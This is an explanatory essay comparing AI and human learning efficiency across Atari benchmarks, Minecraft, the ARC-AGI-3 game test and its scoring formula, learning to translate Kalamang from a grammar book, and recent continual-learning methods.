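Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1. The human scores are the averages of professional players in DeepMind's DQN study, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports that these players learned each game under the same limit on play as the programs. The hours of play are therefore about equal, but the players also had a lifetime of prior experience, which most programs lacked.

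EfficientZero was the first program to beat the human reference on both the mean and the median. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, then reported a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 for its successor. By their figures it beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, but its results varied enormously:

| Game | EfficientZero V2's score relative to people |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 13.8 |
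| Demon Attack | 12.4 |
| Pong | 1.18 |
| Alien | 0.19 |
| Amidar | 0.10 |
| Chopper Command | 0.06 |
| Seaquest | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 |

Breakout and Demon Attack alone add about 1.0 to the mean, so the median is the better summary. The program scored 20.8 out of a possible 21 in Pong. The cultured neurons played a simplified version of that game badly.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. *DyMoDreamer* points out that random play almost never gets it across within the limit, so a program may never learn that crossing scores. A person who sees a chicken and a road can immediately make a good guess at the goal. This is similar to what Dubey and colleagues found about exploration. Exploration also matters in ARC-AGI-3, a newer test with unfamiliar games and no instructions.

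Other programs do better at some of these games. One called BBF came close to the human score in Freeway and slightly beat it in Chopper Command. In Private Eye, the best program that Wang's team compared got only about 1% of the way from random play to the human score. With no limit on practice, however, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human reference in all 57 games of a larger Atari set in 2020. The slowest game took it nearly 80 billion frames, or about 40 years of continuous play.

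Newer results have not changed these findings much. *DyMoDreamer*, which doesn't search ahead before each move, reached a mean of 1.57 and a median of 0.71. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) describes a method that still reaches only about 15% of the human score in Alien and 16% in Amidar. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) again allows 200 million frames, as DQN did, for ten challenging games.

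*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) is more relevant to generality because it used one model for all the Atari 100k games, whereas other programs usually learn each game separately. It scored 1.10, and an earlier method scored 1.14 when the model's developers reran it. Sharing one model lowered the score only slightly, though the 26 games have a similar picture and the same controls.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

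In Minecraft, a player explores a large three-dimensional world, gathers materials and makes tools from them. Getting a diamond takes a long chain of steps, including making a wooden, a stone and an iron pickaxe. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a program called Dreamer 4 to get diamonds without letting it play the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, equal to about 318 days of playing eight hours a day.

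Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognise when they had completed a task. Finally, it practised by trial and error inside its own predictions. In 1,000 one-hour test games, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An earlier program from OpenAI learned from about 100 times as many hours of video and found no diamonds.

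People who know Minecraft take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so Dreamer 4 performs far worse than they do. It also had help, since a fixed list of prompts determined which task it attempted next. How it compares with beginners is unclear because the team didn't test any. Its most promising result is that it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well when only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video included the players' actions as when all of them did. People also learn games by watching others, and video without recorded actions is plentiful.

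### Does imagined practice count?

The two-hour figure for EfficientZero V2 includes only real play, not the practice the program gets from replaying stored play many times and searching ahead in its model. It searches both before each real move and from the positions it replays. In the settings that Wang and colleagues published, the program trains once on a batch of 256 stored positions for each real step, and each search in the Atari version takes 16 imagined steps. One step lasts a fifteenth of a second.

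| Kind of practice | Steps | Time at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Real play | 100,000 | 1.9 hours |
| Searches before real moves | 1.6 million | 30 hours |
| Replayed positions | 25.6 million | 20 days |
| Searches from replayed positions | 410 million | 316 days |
| **Total** | **437 million** | **337 days** |

The program had about as much real play as the human player, but over 4,000 times as much practice in total. This total is rough and probably low, because it leaves out the five further steps that the program predicts from each replayed position during training.

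The choice also affects comparisons between programs. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, an earlier version of Dreamer 4. One part of DreamerV3 learns to predict the game and imagines 15 steps at a time. Another part learns to act from those imagined steps, so it trains on 15 times as many frames. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this makes a direct comparison with its own method difficult.

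Byrnes argues that anyone comparing AI with people should care about the full amount of experience, including what is simulated or replayed. For example, AlphaZero played about 40 million games of chess against itself. (The 11,500-year calculation uses 21 million games.) Suppose later work showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally. Byrnes would find that interesting, but would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He adds that people replaying a memory mostly aren't paying attention to the outside world, so their replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it.

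There is a good case for counting only real play when measuring how much data a learner needs. Imagined games contain no new information about the real one, so everything EfficientZero V2 learned about Breakout came from less than two hours of real play. Byrnes accepts that saving data this way is useful when data is scarce and computation is plentiful. For example, a robot that breaks when it falls can practice with any number of imagined falls without being damaged.

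But the result doesn't show that the program learns as people do, unless people also practise this much without noticing. Another participant in the discussion suggested that they might, through unconscious simulations that run much faster than real life. Byrnes didn't find this plausible. In 2002, though, Albert Lee and Matthew Wilson reported that sleeping rats' brains replayed the activity from a run along a track about 20 times as fast as it had first occurred. Even at that speed, 337 days of practice would take about 17 days, but the people in Tsividis's experiment learned new games in minutes. To match the program's practice, they would have had to run a great many simulations at once, and nobody has shown that brains do this.

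Byrnes is therefore probably right that people need far less practice than these programs, even where both need a similar amount of real play. The extra practice may hardly matter to a developer, since *Mixture-of-World Models* took only about three and a half hours to train for each Atari game on consumer graphics cards.

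## The ARC-AGI-3 test of learning by exploration

Most of the Atari programs began with almost no knowledge, while the people they competed against had a lifetime of it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games meant to make the starting points more equal. François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released it in March 2026. By September the best score had risen from 0.5% to 62.7%, or to 99.9% when the model could use its developer's own memory features.

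### Chollet's definition and the first two tests

The ARC tests are based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that this definition covers everything people mean by the word, but accepts that learning efficiently is one way of being intelligent.

The tests are designed to make priors more equal by limiting which ones are useful. A player should need only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that one shape can be inside another, that things fall, and that some things pursue goals. The designers leave out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so knowing more facts gives little advantage. But priors can still be unequal, because a system may lack core knowledge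 or have had years of practice at similar puzzles.

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2. Language models did badly until late 2024, when developers began to train them to reason at length before answering. By November 2026, the best scores in ARC Prize's *Results* were 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Training on similar puzzles may partly explain these scores. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 is also doubtful. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed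 (updated)* argues that the foundation's own data imply a score of about 53%.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation keeps 55 for testing companies' models and another 55 for its competition.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. The standard prompt tells a language model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply with an action. A player might press a key, see a block move, guess that the key controls it, and steer it into other blocks to see what happens.

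Each game has at least six levels, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels across the public games. The first level is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for some first levels. They also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

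The foundation recorded 486 members of the public making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. (ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 people.) Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. A game qualified for the test if at least two of the ten finished every level. So the foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

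### How the score works

For each level, the ARC Prize Foundation ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they used, and uses the middle person's count as the baseline. With an even number of people, it uses the less efficient of the middle two, so the baseline is third place whether four or five people finish. Thinking doesn't count as an action, but restarting a level does, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

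If the baseline for level l is h actions and the system uses a actions, its score for the level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

or zero if it doesn't finish. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the 1.15 as well, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115% as the maximum.) Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. For a game with n levels of which the system finishes the first k, the score is

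$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first fraction is a cap, so a system can't make up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. The final result is the average over all games.

Here is an invented game with six levels, in which a system gets stuck on the fifth:

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
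|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 115% (capped) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | unfinished | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the system scores 6.46/21, or about 31%. This is below the cap of 10/21, or 48%, so the cap doesn't change the score. The system finished two-thirds of the levels and used 135 actions on them, against a baseline of 100.

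The foundation squares the ratio to penalise blind trial and error. In a 2025 preview contest, the winning program mainly learned which actions would change the screen and tried those, relying on chance to win. To save money, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any level the model finishes is worth at least 4%.

The commenter momom2 objects in *momom2's Shortform* that the rule guarantees a high human score, penalizes slightly worse performance and hides better performance. This is largely right, because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up, and people who finished with more actions than the baseline lose a lot of credit, while those who used fewer gain at most 15%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average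 tester would score 48% on the public games. The estimate is plausible, although OpenAI wanted its own models to look better. A model that scores 30% may therefore be much closer to an ordinary person than it appears from the score.

### The scores in 2026

A harness is the program that connects a model to a game. It sends the model each new screen, passes the model's action to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see. The foundation's standard harness works the same way for every company's models.

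| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The March figure comes from the paper's April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of ten people. Progress was slow between March and July. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16%, but a short testing window left time for only one setting, and the score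 might have been higher with more reasoning.

The standard-harness scores for October and November come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report for a small technology site, so they are less certain than the foundation's own figures. The foundation lists one score per model without naming the harness, but the 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

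Not all recent models do well on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. Being able to work out a rule from examples evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can discover a game's rules by playing it.

### Why the harness makes such a difference

According to OpenAI, the standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action. The model can still see its past moves and the notes it wrote with them, but when this record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest part. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 full screens. A person under the same limits would forget their reasoning after each move and have to rely on notes, gradually losing the oldest ones.

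The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and replaces old material with a summary. OpenAI tried the same two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much as before.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. In the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. In the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest level, 17.5% at "low", and 35.2% at "none". Oddly, it scored higher at "none" than at "low", perhaps because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its reasoning into its notes, which the harness keeps.

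News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW notes that these scores come from different harnesses and admits that it had made the same comparison. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

Using the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer, because people could remember what they had thought a minute earlier. The adapter also isn't a special aid for this test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as saying that harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format are ruled out, but general settings that any customer can use are acceptable.

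Harnesses built for the test can have an even larger effect. With one designed at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores from July 2026 of 99% to 100% on the public games. One of the listed programs records every screen and tests each guess about the rules against that record before it takes another action. The programs' designers could study the public games, so these scores partly measure the designers' intelligence. Astra's results in the adapter don't have this problem.

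### Learning or practice?

Astra's play supports the view that current AI can learn a new task from little experience. In the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who finished the level. The score would not reflect most of Astra's advantage. In one game, Astra invented a shorthand for the moving parts and wrote out the order in which to lengthen and shorten them. ARC Prize found that a model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as people do, though it had expected models to still need more actions than people even after they could win.

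Training for this kind of game might explain part of the result. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and describes a test on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game before its first move, because the game used common mechanics. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't identify what Anthropic trained on.

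Preparation can help even with the private games. Tufa Labs, which also won the preview contest, won the 2026 competition with a score of 72.56% using an offline system, according to Faisal. That competition allows methods designed for ARC-AGI-3.

However, a model can't learn the rules of a new game just by practising on other games. Practice can give it good habits, such as trying each key once, and a stock of likely rules, but the model still has to find out which rules apply. People also bring experience from other video games, and the testers played about nine ARC games per session, so most of their attempts came after they had got used to the format. Astra's score most likely reflects both practice at similar games and learning during play, but the published results don't show how much each contributed.

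All the learning during play was in-context, so the model would not remember a game once the record of it was gone, whereas a person can remember a game the next day without notes. The result therefore undermines the claim that current architectures can't learn quickly, but not the claim that they lack continual learning.

### Does the test favour human eyes?

People see the grid as a picture, while language models in this test receive it as text. Two vertically adjacent cells are 64 cells apart in the text, so the model has to infer that they are neighbours. This is a milder form of the scrambling in LeCun's thought experiment about the optic nerve.

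In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Keya Hu and colleagues treated ARC-AGI-1 as a task of turning one picture into another. They trained an image network with only 18 million parameters on ARC puzzles, without any text. It scored 54.5%, and a combination of networks scored 60.4%, about the same as an average person. So priors about pictures help a lot with the static puzzles, and a language model may fail them partly because it receives them as text.

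ARC-AGI-3 also favours test-takers with human priors. Its designers removed meaningful pictures such as keys and ladders but kept objects that stand out from the background, which Dubey and colleagues had found to be the most valuable cue. This bias is deliberate, because Chollet wants general AI to start from human-like priors. It could have made AI's low scores in early 2026 misleading, but the format didn't prevent success, since Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on one game while receiving the screen as text. Astra later overcame the same handicap throughout the test, so this bias is no reason to discount the high scores.

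### What counting actions leaves out

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but the two are the same only if nothing before the first action matters. The score doesn't account for a human player's lifetime of experience or a model's pretraining. If a company doubled a model's training data and the model then needed one fewer action per level, its score would rise. Yet by Chollet's definition, which counts priors and experience against a system, the model might have become less intelligent.

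Computation during play doesn't count either, and a player can often save actions by thinking longer. The testers earned a bonus for each game they solved, not for using few actions, so they had little reason to think hard before pressing a key. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $342 a game. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The run with Astra's private reasoning turned off cost more than its best run, at $23,457.

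ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is general AI, and said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system is. The games are small, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, still described Astra's result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That is fair for the number of actions Astra needed to learn these games, but not for the amount of data and computation needed to produce Astra.

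## A person and a language model learning from the same grammar book

A fairer comparison would give an educated person and a pretrained language model the same textbook and then the same exam. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues came close to this in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). They chose Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers on an island off western New Guinea. It hardly appears on the internet, so language models had learned almost nothing about it in pretraining. A linguist who didn't know Kalamang studied the same material as the models.

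### The Kalamang test

The textbook is a grammar of about 500 pages that explains the language's sounds, word forms and sentence structure. It also contains more than 1,000 example sentences with translations. The learners had a word list too, and some 400 further pairs of sentences (*Cartridges* (2025) counts 375). They then translated 50 short sentences in each direction:

| | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
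|---|---|---|
| Best language model (2023) | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Linguist | 51.6 | 57.0 |

These are chrF scores, which measure how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a correct one. P is the share of the translation's runs that also occur in the correct version, and R is the share of the correct version's runs that occur in the translation. A program averages each over runs of one to six characters and combines them:

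$$\text{chrF} = 100 \times \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

Suppose the correct translation is "the dog slept" and a learner writes "the dog sleeps". Without spaces, the correct translation has nine three-letter runs, the learner's has ten, and they share seven. So P is 7/10, R is 7/9, and the score for three-letter runs is 76.

A translation can earn points without making sense. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 when translating into Kalamang without being given any material. A score of 57 therefore doesn't mean that 57% of the translation is right. The measure is also not very sensitive to word order. A variant called chrF++ partly corrects this by also counting whole words and pairs of words.

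The linguist had one clear advantage in 2023, because the whole book didn't fit in the models' prompts and Tanzer's team had to select parts of it. In 2024 Google put the entire book into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 59.1 for translation into Kalamang, against the linguist's 57.0. Shaw's team got 59.0 when they repeated the test, and between 56.6 and 58.2 with GPT-4.1. Scores on so few sentences have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the models and the linguist did about equally well.

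*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out other weaknesses in the test. The sentences were easy, and the linguist could learn more Kalamang from the test itself. Google also asked the linguist to rate their own translations as well as the model's. And one linguist doesn't represent people in general, since most would find a 500-page academic grammar very hard to use.

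### What the models learned from the book

Aycock's team wanted to know which part of the book had taught the models, so they separated its example sentences and word translations from its explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Google's model, and measured the results in chrF++:

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
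| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Five similar examples for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations make up over 80% of the book but added little to the scores. Even the 3.6 points they seemed to add in translation into Kalamang shrank to 0.7 when the team laid out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word translation under each. Scores depended mostly on how many of the test's words appeared in the prompt.

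Aycock and colleagues tentatively suggest that people learn differently, because people tend to learn problem-solving better from explained examples than from examples alone. But nobody tested a person with only the book's examples, so we don't know how much the explanations helped the linguist. The book's author also wrote it to describe the language to other linguists, not to teach it. Gemini could use some grammatical information too. It was best at telling real Kalamang sentences from ones with their words out of order when it had the examples plus a standardised description of the language's grammatical features.

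Shaw's team ran a harder test with Kanuri, a language with nearly 10 million speakers in and around north-eastern Nigeria. They digitised a printed grammar, so GPT-4.1 was unlikely to have been trained on it. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 sentences using the grammar and a dictionary, and GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences. Judges then compared each translation with a native speaker's without knowing which was which. In the last two columns, a score of 100 would mean that the judges chose these translations as often as the native speaker's.

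| | chrF | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguist with grammar and dictionary | 19.3 | 27 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 with grammar and dictionary | 17.7 | 21 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 with example sentences and dictionary | 19.2 | 29 | 15 |

To judge accuracy, native speakers first translated the Kanuri back into English. The model's translation of advice to stay away from people who shout in public came back as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

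The differences between the linguist and the model are mostly within one standard deviation. Both did badly, which suggests that a grammar and a dictionary are not enough for anyone to translate complicated sentences well. This is better evidence than the Kalamang scores because people judged the meaning, though again only one linguist took part.

### Newer models and unfamiliar languages

*The IOL-AI Challenge* reports on a related test that used new problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in which school students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from a small set of examples. A jury gave Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, a score equivalent to a gold medal. The problems contain enough clues to solve them, so they demand more reasoning and much less vocabulary than ordinary translation.

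Training can also improve how well a model uses reference material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a few dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for each sentence it had to translate. They trained it by rewarding high chrF scores on translations in eleven languages, then tested it on Kalamang, which was not one of them. Its chrF score for translation into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6. The score was 26.3 when the team trained and tested the model without the dictionary entries, 27.3 without the example sentences and 33.2 without the grammar passages.

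Grammar passages therefore still contributed little, although the model was given only two at a time. A grammar may be more useful as a source of exercises. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes a model trained on artificial text derived from grammar books. It learned to put Kalamang adjectives and nouns into English order, but when it hadn't learned a word, it repeated others or generated unrelated content.

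### How a model learns from its prompt

Gemini and GPT-4.1 learned Kalamang in context, without any change to their parameters. The grammar book includes a sentence about a dog eating a fish, which contains the words *bal* (dog) and *sor* (fish). In simplified terms, this is what happens when a model later translates "the dog is asleep".

1. The model turns every token in the prompt into a list of numbers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "dog" in the book's translation come to reflect its link with *bal*.

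2. From these numbers, the attention operation computes a key and a value for every token. The key is what later tokens can search for, and the value is the information they get if they find it.

3. When the model is about to write the Kalamang word for "dog", it computes a query, another list of numbers, and compares it with every key. The better a key matches, the more weight its value gets:

$$\text{result} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

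Here s_i is how well the query matches token i's key, and v_i is that token's value. If three tokens have match scores of 5, 1 and 0, the first gets about 98% of the weight.

4. The result passes through further layers and raises the probability of *bal* as the next token.

Pretraining produces this ability because ordinary text repeats itself. An article introduces an unusual name and uses it again, so a model that can look back at earlier text predicts the next token better. After enough pretraining, the same operations can find a pattern in a language the model has never seen.

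The first limit is the length of the prompt. The Kanuri grammar alone is more than 300,000 tokens, and both Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.1 accept about a million. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in a million tokens in a little over three weeks.

Long prompts also require a lot of computation, because standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones. A prompt 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. A company can reduce this work by storing the keys and values for a book and reusing them, which was one reason Shaw and colleagues chose GPT-4.1. A longer prompt doesn't always help, either. In Aycock's experiment, five similar examples for each word took about 800 words of prompt and worked better than the whole book for translating into Kalamang, perhaps because the model had less irrelevant text to search.

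Finally, when the session ends, the model loses what it learned from the book. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones. The linguist would presumably still know some Kalamang a month later, but the test didn't measure this because nobody had to translate from memory.

### Catastrophic forgetting and replay in the brain

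The obvious remedy is to go on training the model's parameters as it works. But a network that trains only on something new can quickly lose what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model with just two parameters, a and b, is enough to show why. Its output is

$$y = a x_1 + b x_2.$$

The model's old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, which it does with a = 1 and b = 1. Its new task is to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on the new task alone raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because b has no effect on the new output. The model now outputs 4 on the old task.

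It could have done both tasks, since a = 3 and b = −1 gives the right answer to each. Training would have found these values if it had alternated between old and new examples. A language model has billions of parameters, but each still affects many abilities, and training on new data doesn't show when an old ability is getting worse.

Šnajdr's team saw something similar. They trained another copy of Qwen3-4B the ordinary way, by having it imitate correct translations in the eleven languages. It got better at those languages but worse at using reference material for four of the five unfamiliar ones. Its score for translating into Kachin, a language of Myanmar and its neighbours, fell from 17.7 to 1.3.

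The brain seems to reduce this problem by storing new experience in two stages. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual account. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records the day's events, while the cortex learns general knowledge more slowly. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus replays recent patterns of activity, and the cortex gradually takes in what they have in common. In 1995 James McClelland and colleagues argued that this lets the brain mix new memories with old ones, much as alternating examples would have prevented the problem in the two-parameter model.

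Experiments on rats support part of this account. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of hippocampal activity in which most replay occurs, while rats rested after training. These rats learned a maze more slowly than rats that received the same pulses between bursts. The result shows that the bursts help memory, but not that they prevent catastrophic forgetting.

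People can lose old skills too. In 2003 Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested adults who had been adopted from Korea by French families between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees could no longer tell Korean sentences from sentences in other languages, and brain scans showed no special response to Korean. But they had lived without the language for many years, whereas a network can lose a skill during a short training run.

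### Attempts at continual learning

Developers can imitate replay by mixing old data into new training, but this takes a lot of computation if a model has to learn something every day. Several recent methods try to reduce that computation.

One is to have the model write its own study material. SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in 2025, rewards a model for turning a passage into notes that are useful to train on. In the Sleep method of Behrouz and colleagues, a model first copies recent learning into newly activated parameters, so that it overwrites less of what it knew. It then "dreams", meaning that it generates practice examples and trains on them. They asked small models questions about passages that were no longer in the prompt:

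| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passages, without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, best version | 48.9% | 46.2% |

The model learned almost nothing usable from training without dreaming. Restating the material helped much more, and the Sleep method without dreaming reached only about 36%. Even in the best result, the model failed to answer more than half the questions correctly, and Sleep's developers made the comparison.

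Test-time training is a more temporary method in which the model briefly adjusts its parameters on the examples in one problem before answering it. In the same paper, a model with a billion parameters solved none of a set of ARC puzzles in context, 10% with test-time training, 72.5% with SEAL and 80% with Sleep. But the set had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had filtered out those that standard methods couldn't solve, so these percentages are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on ARC as a whole.

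Nested learning changes the architecture. In a system called Hope, some parts update often and others rarely, so a slower part may still hold what a fast part overwrites. The Sleep paper tested versions of Hope on Kalamang and Manchu, a nearly extinct language of north-eastern China. When models learned both in turn using ordinary in-context learning, their performance fell most of the way back to its level before they had seen either language. The version of Hope with the most stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned one language alone. Ordinary training on the two languages did worse than in-context learning on at least one of them.

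This is the most direct evidence that a changed architecture can retain one new language while learning another. But it covers only two languages, while a person at work adds knowledge for decades. Nobody has shown that Hope or Sleep can let a frontier model do the same.

Developers can also keep the memory outside the model. *Cartridges* introduces a small trained file, called a cartridge, that replaces the stored keys and values of a long document. The model can load it in any later session without reading the document again, so reusing a book takes fewer resources. Somebody still has to choose the book and train the cartridge first.

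Notes are simpler, because the model can write them as it works and read them next time. Epoch AI tested this with part of a card game, Earthborne Rangers, that takes people two to four hours to play through once. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the rulebook, had them play up to 30 times, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. They didn't improve, and they stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. Their failure to master the game is unsurprising, since people may need dozens of games to do so. Their lack of any improvement is more worrying, although newer models may make better use of notes.

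### How much data another skill needs

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that models learn inefficiently even after pretraining. He writes that an AI needs 100 professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person doesn't. As evidence, he cites the training-data industry, which earns billions of dollars a year. Its companies advertise for specialists to convert old files into polished Word documents and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. By his account, teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and marking guides.

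This shows what AI companies find worth buying. It may be much more than a model needs to become competent, because the companies spread the cost over so many uses. A company also wants the model to handle every common kind of securities filing, while a new lawyer may need only a few kinds and can ask a colleague about the rest.

The Kalamang results are the best evidence against Patel's claim. A pretrained model given one grammar book, a word list and a few hundred extra sentences translated simple sentences about as well as a linguist with the same material. Patel's claim is therefore wrong if it covers every way a model can pick up a skill.

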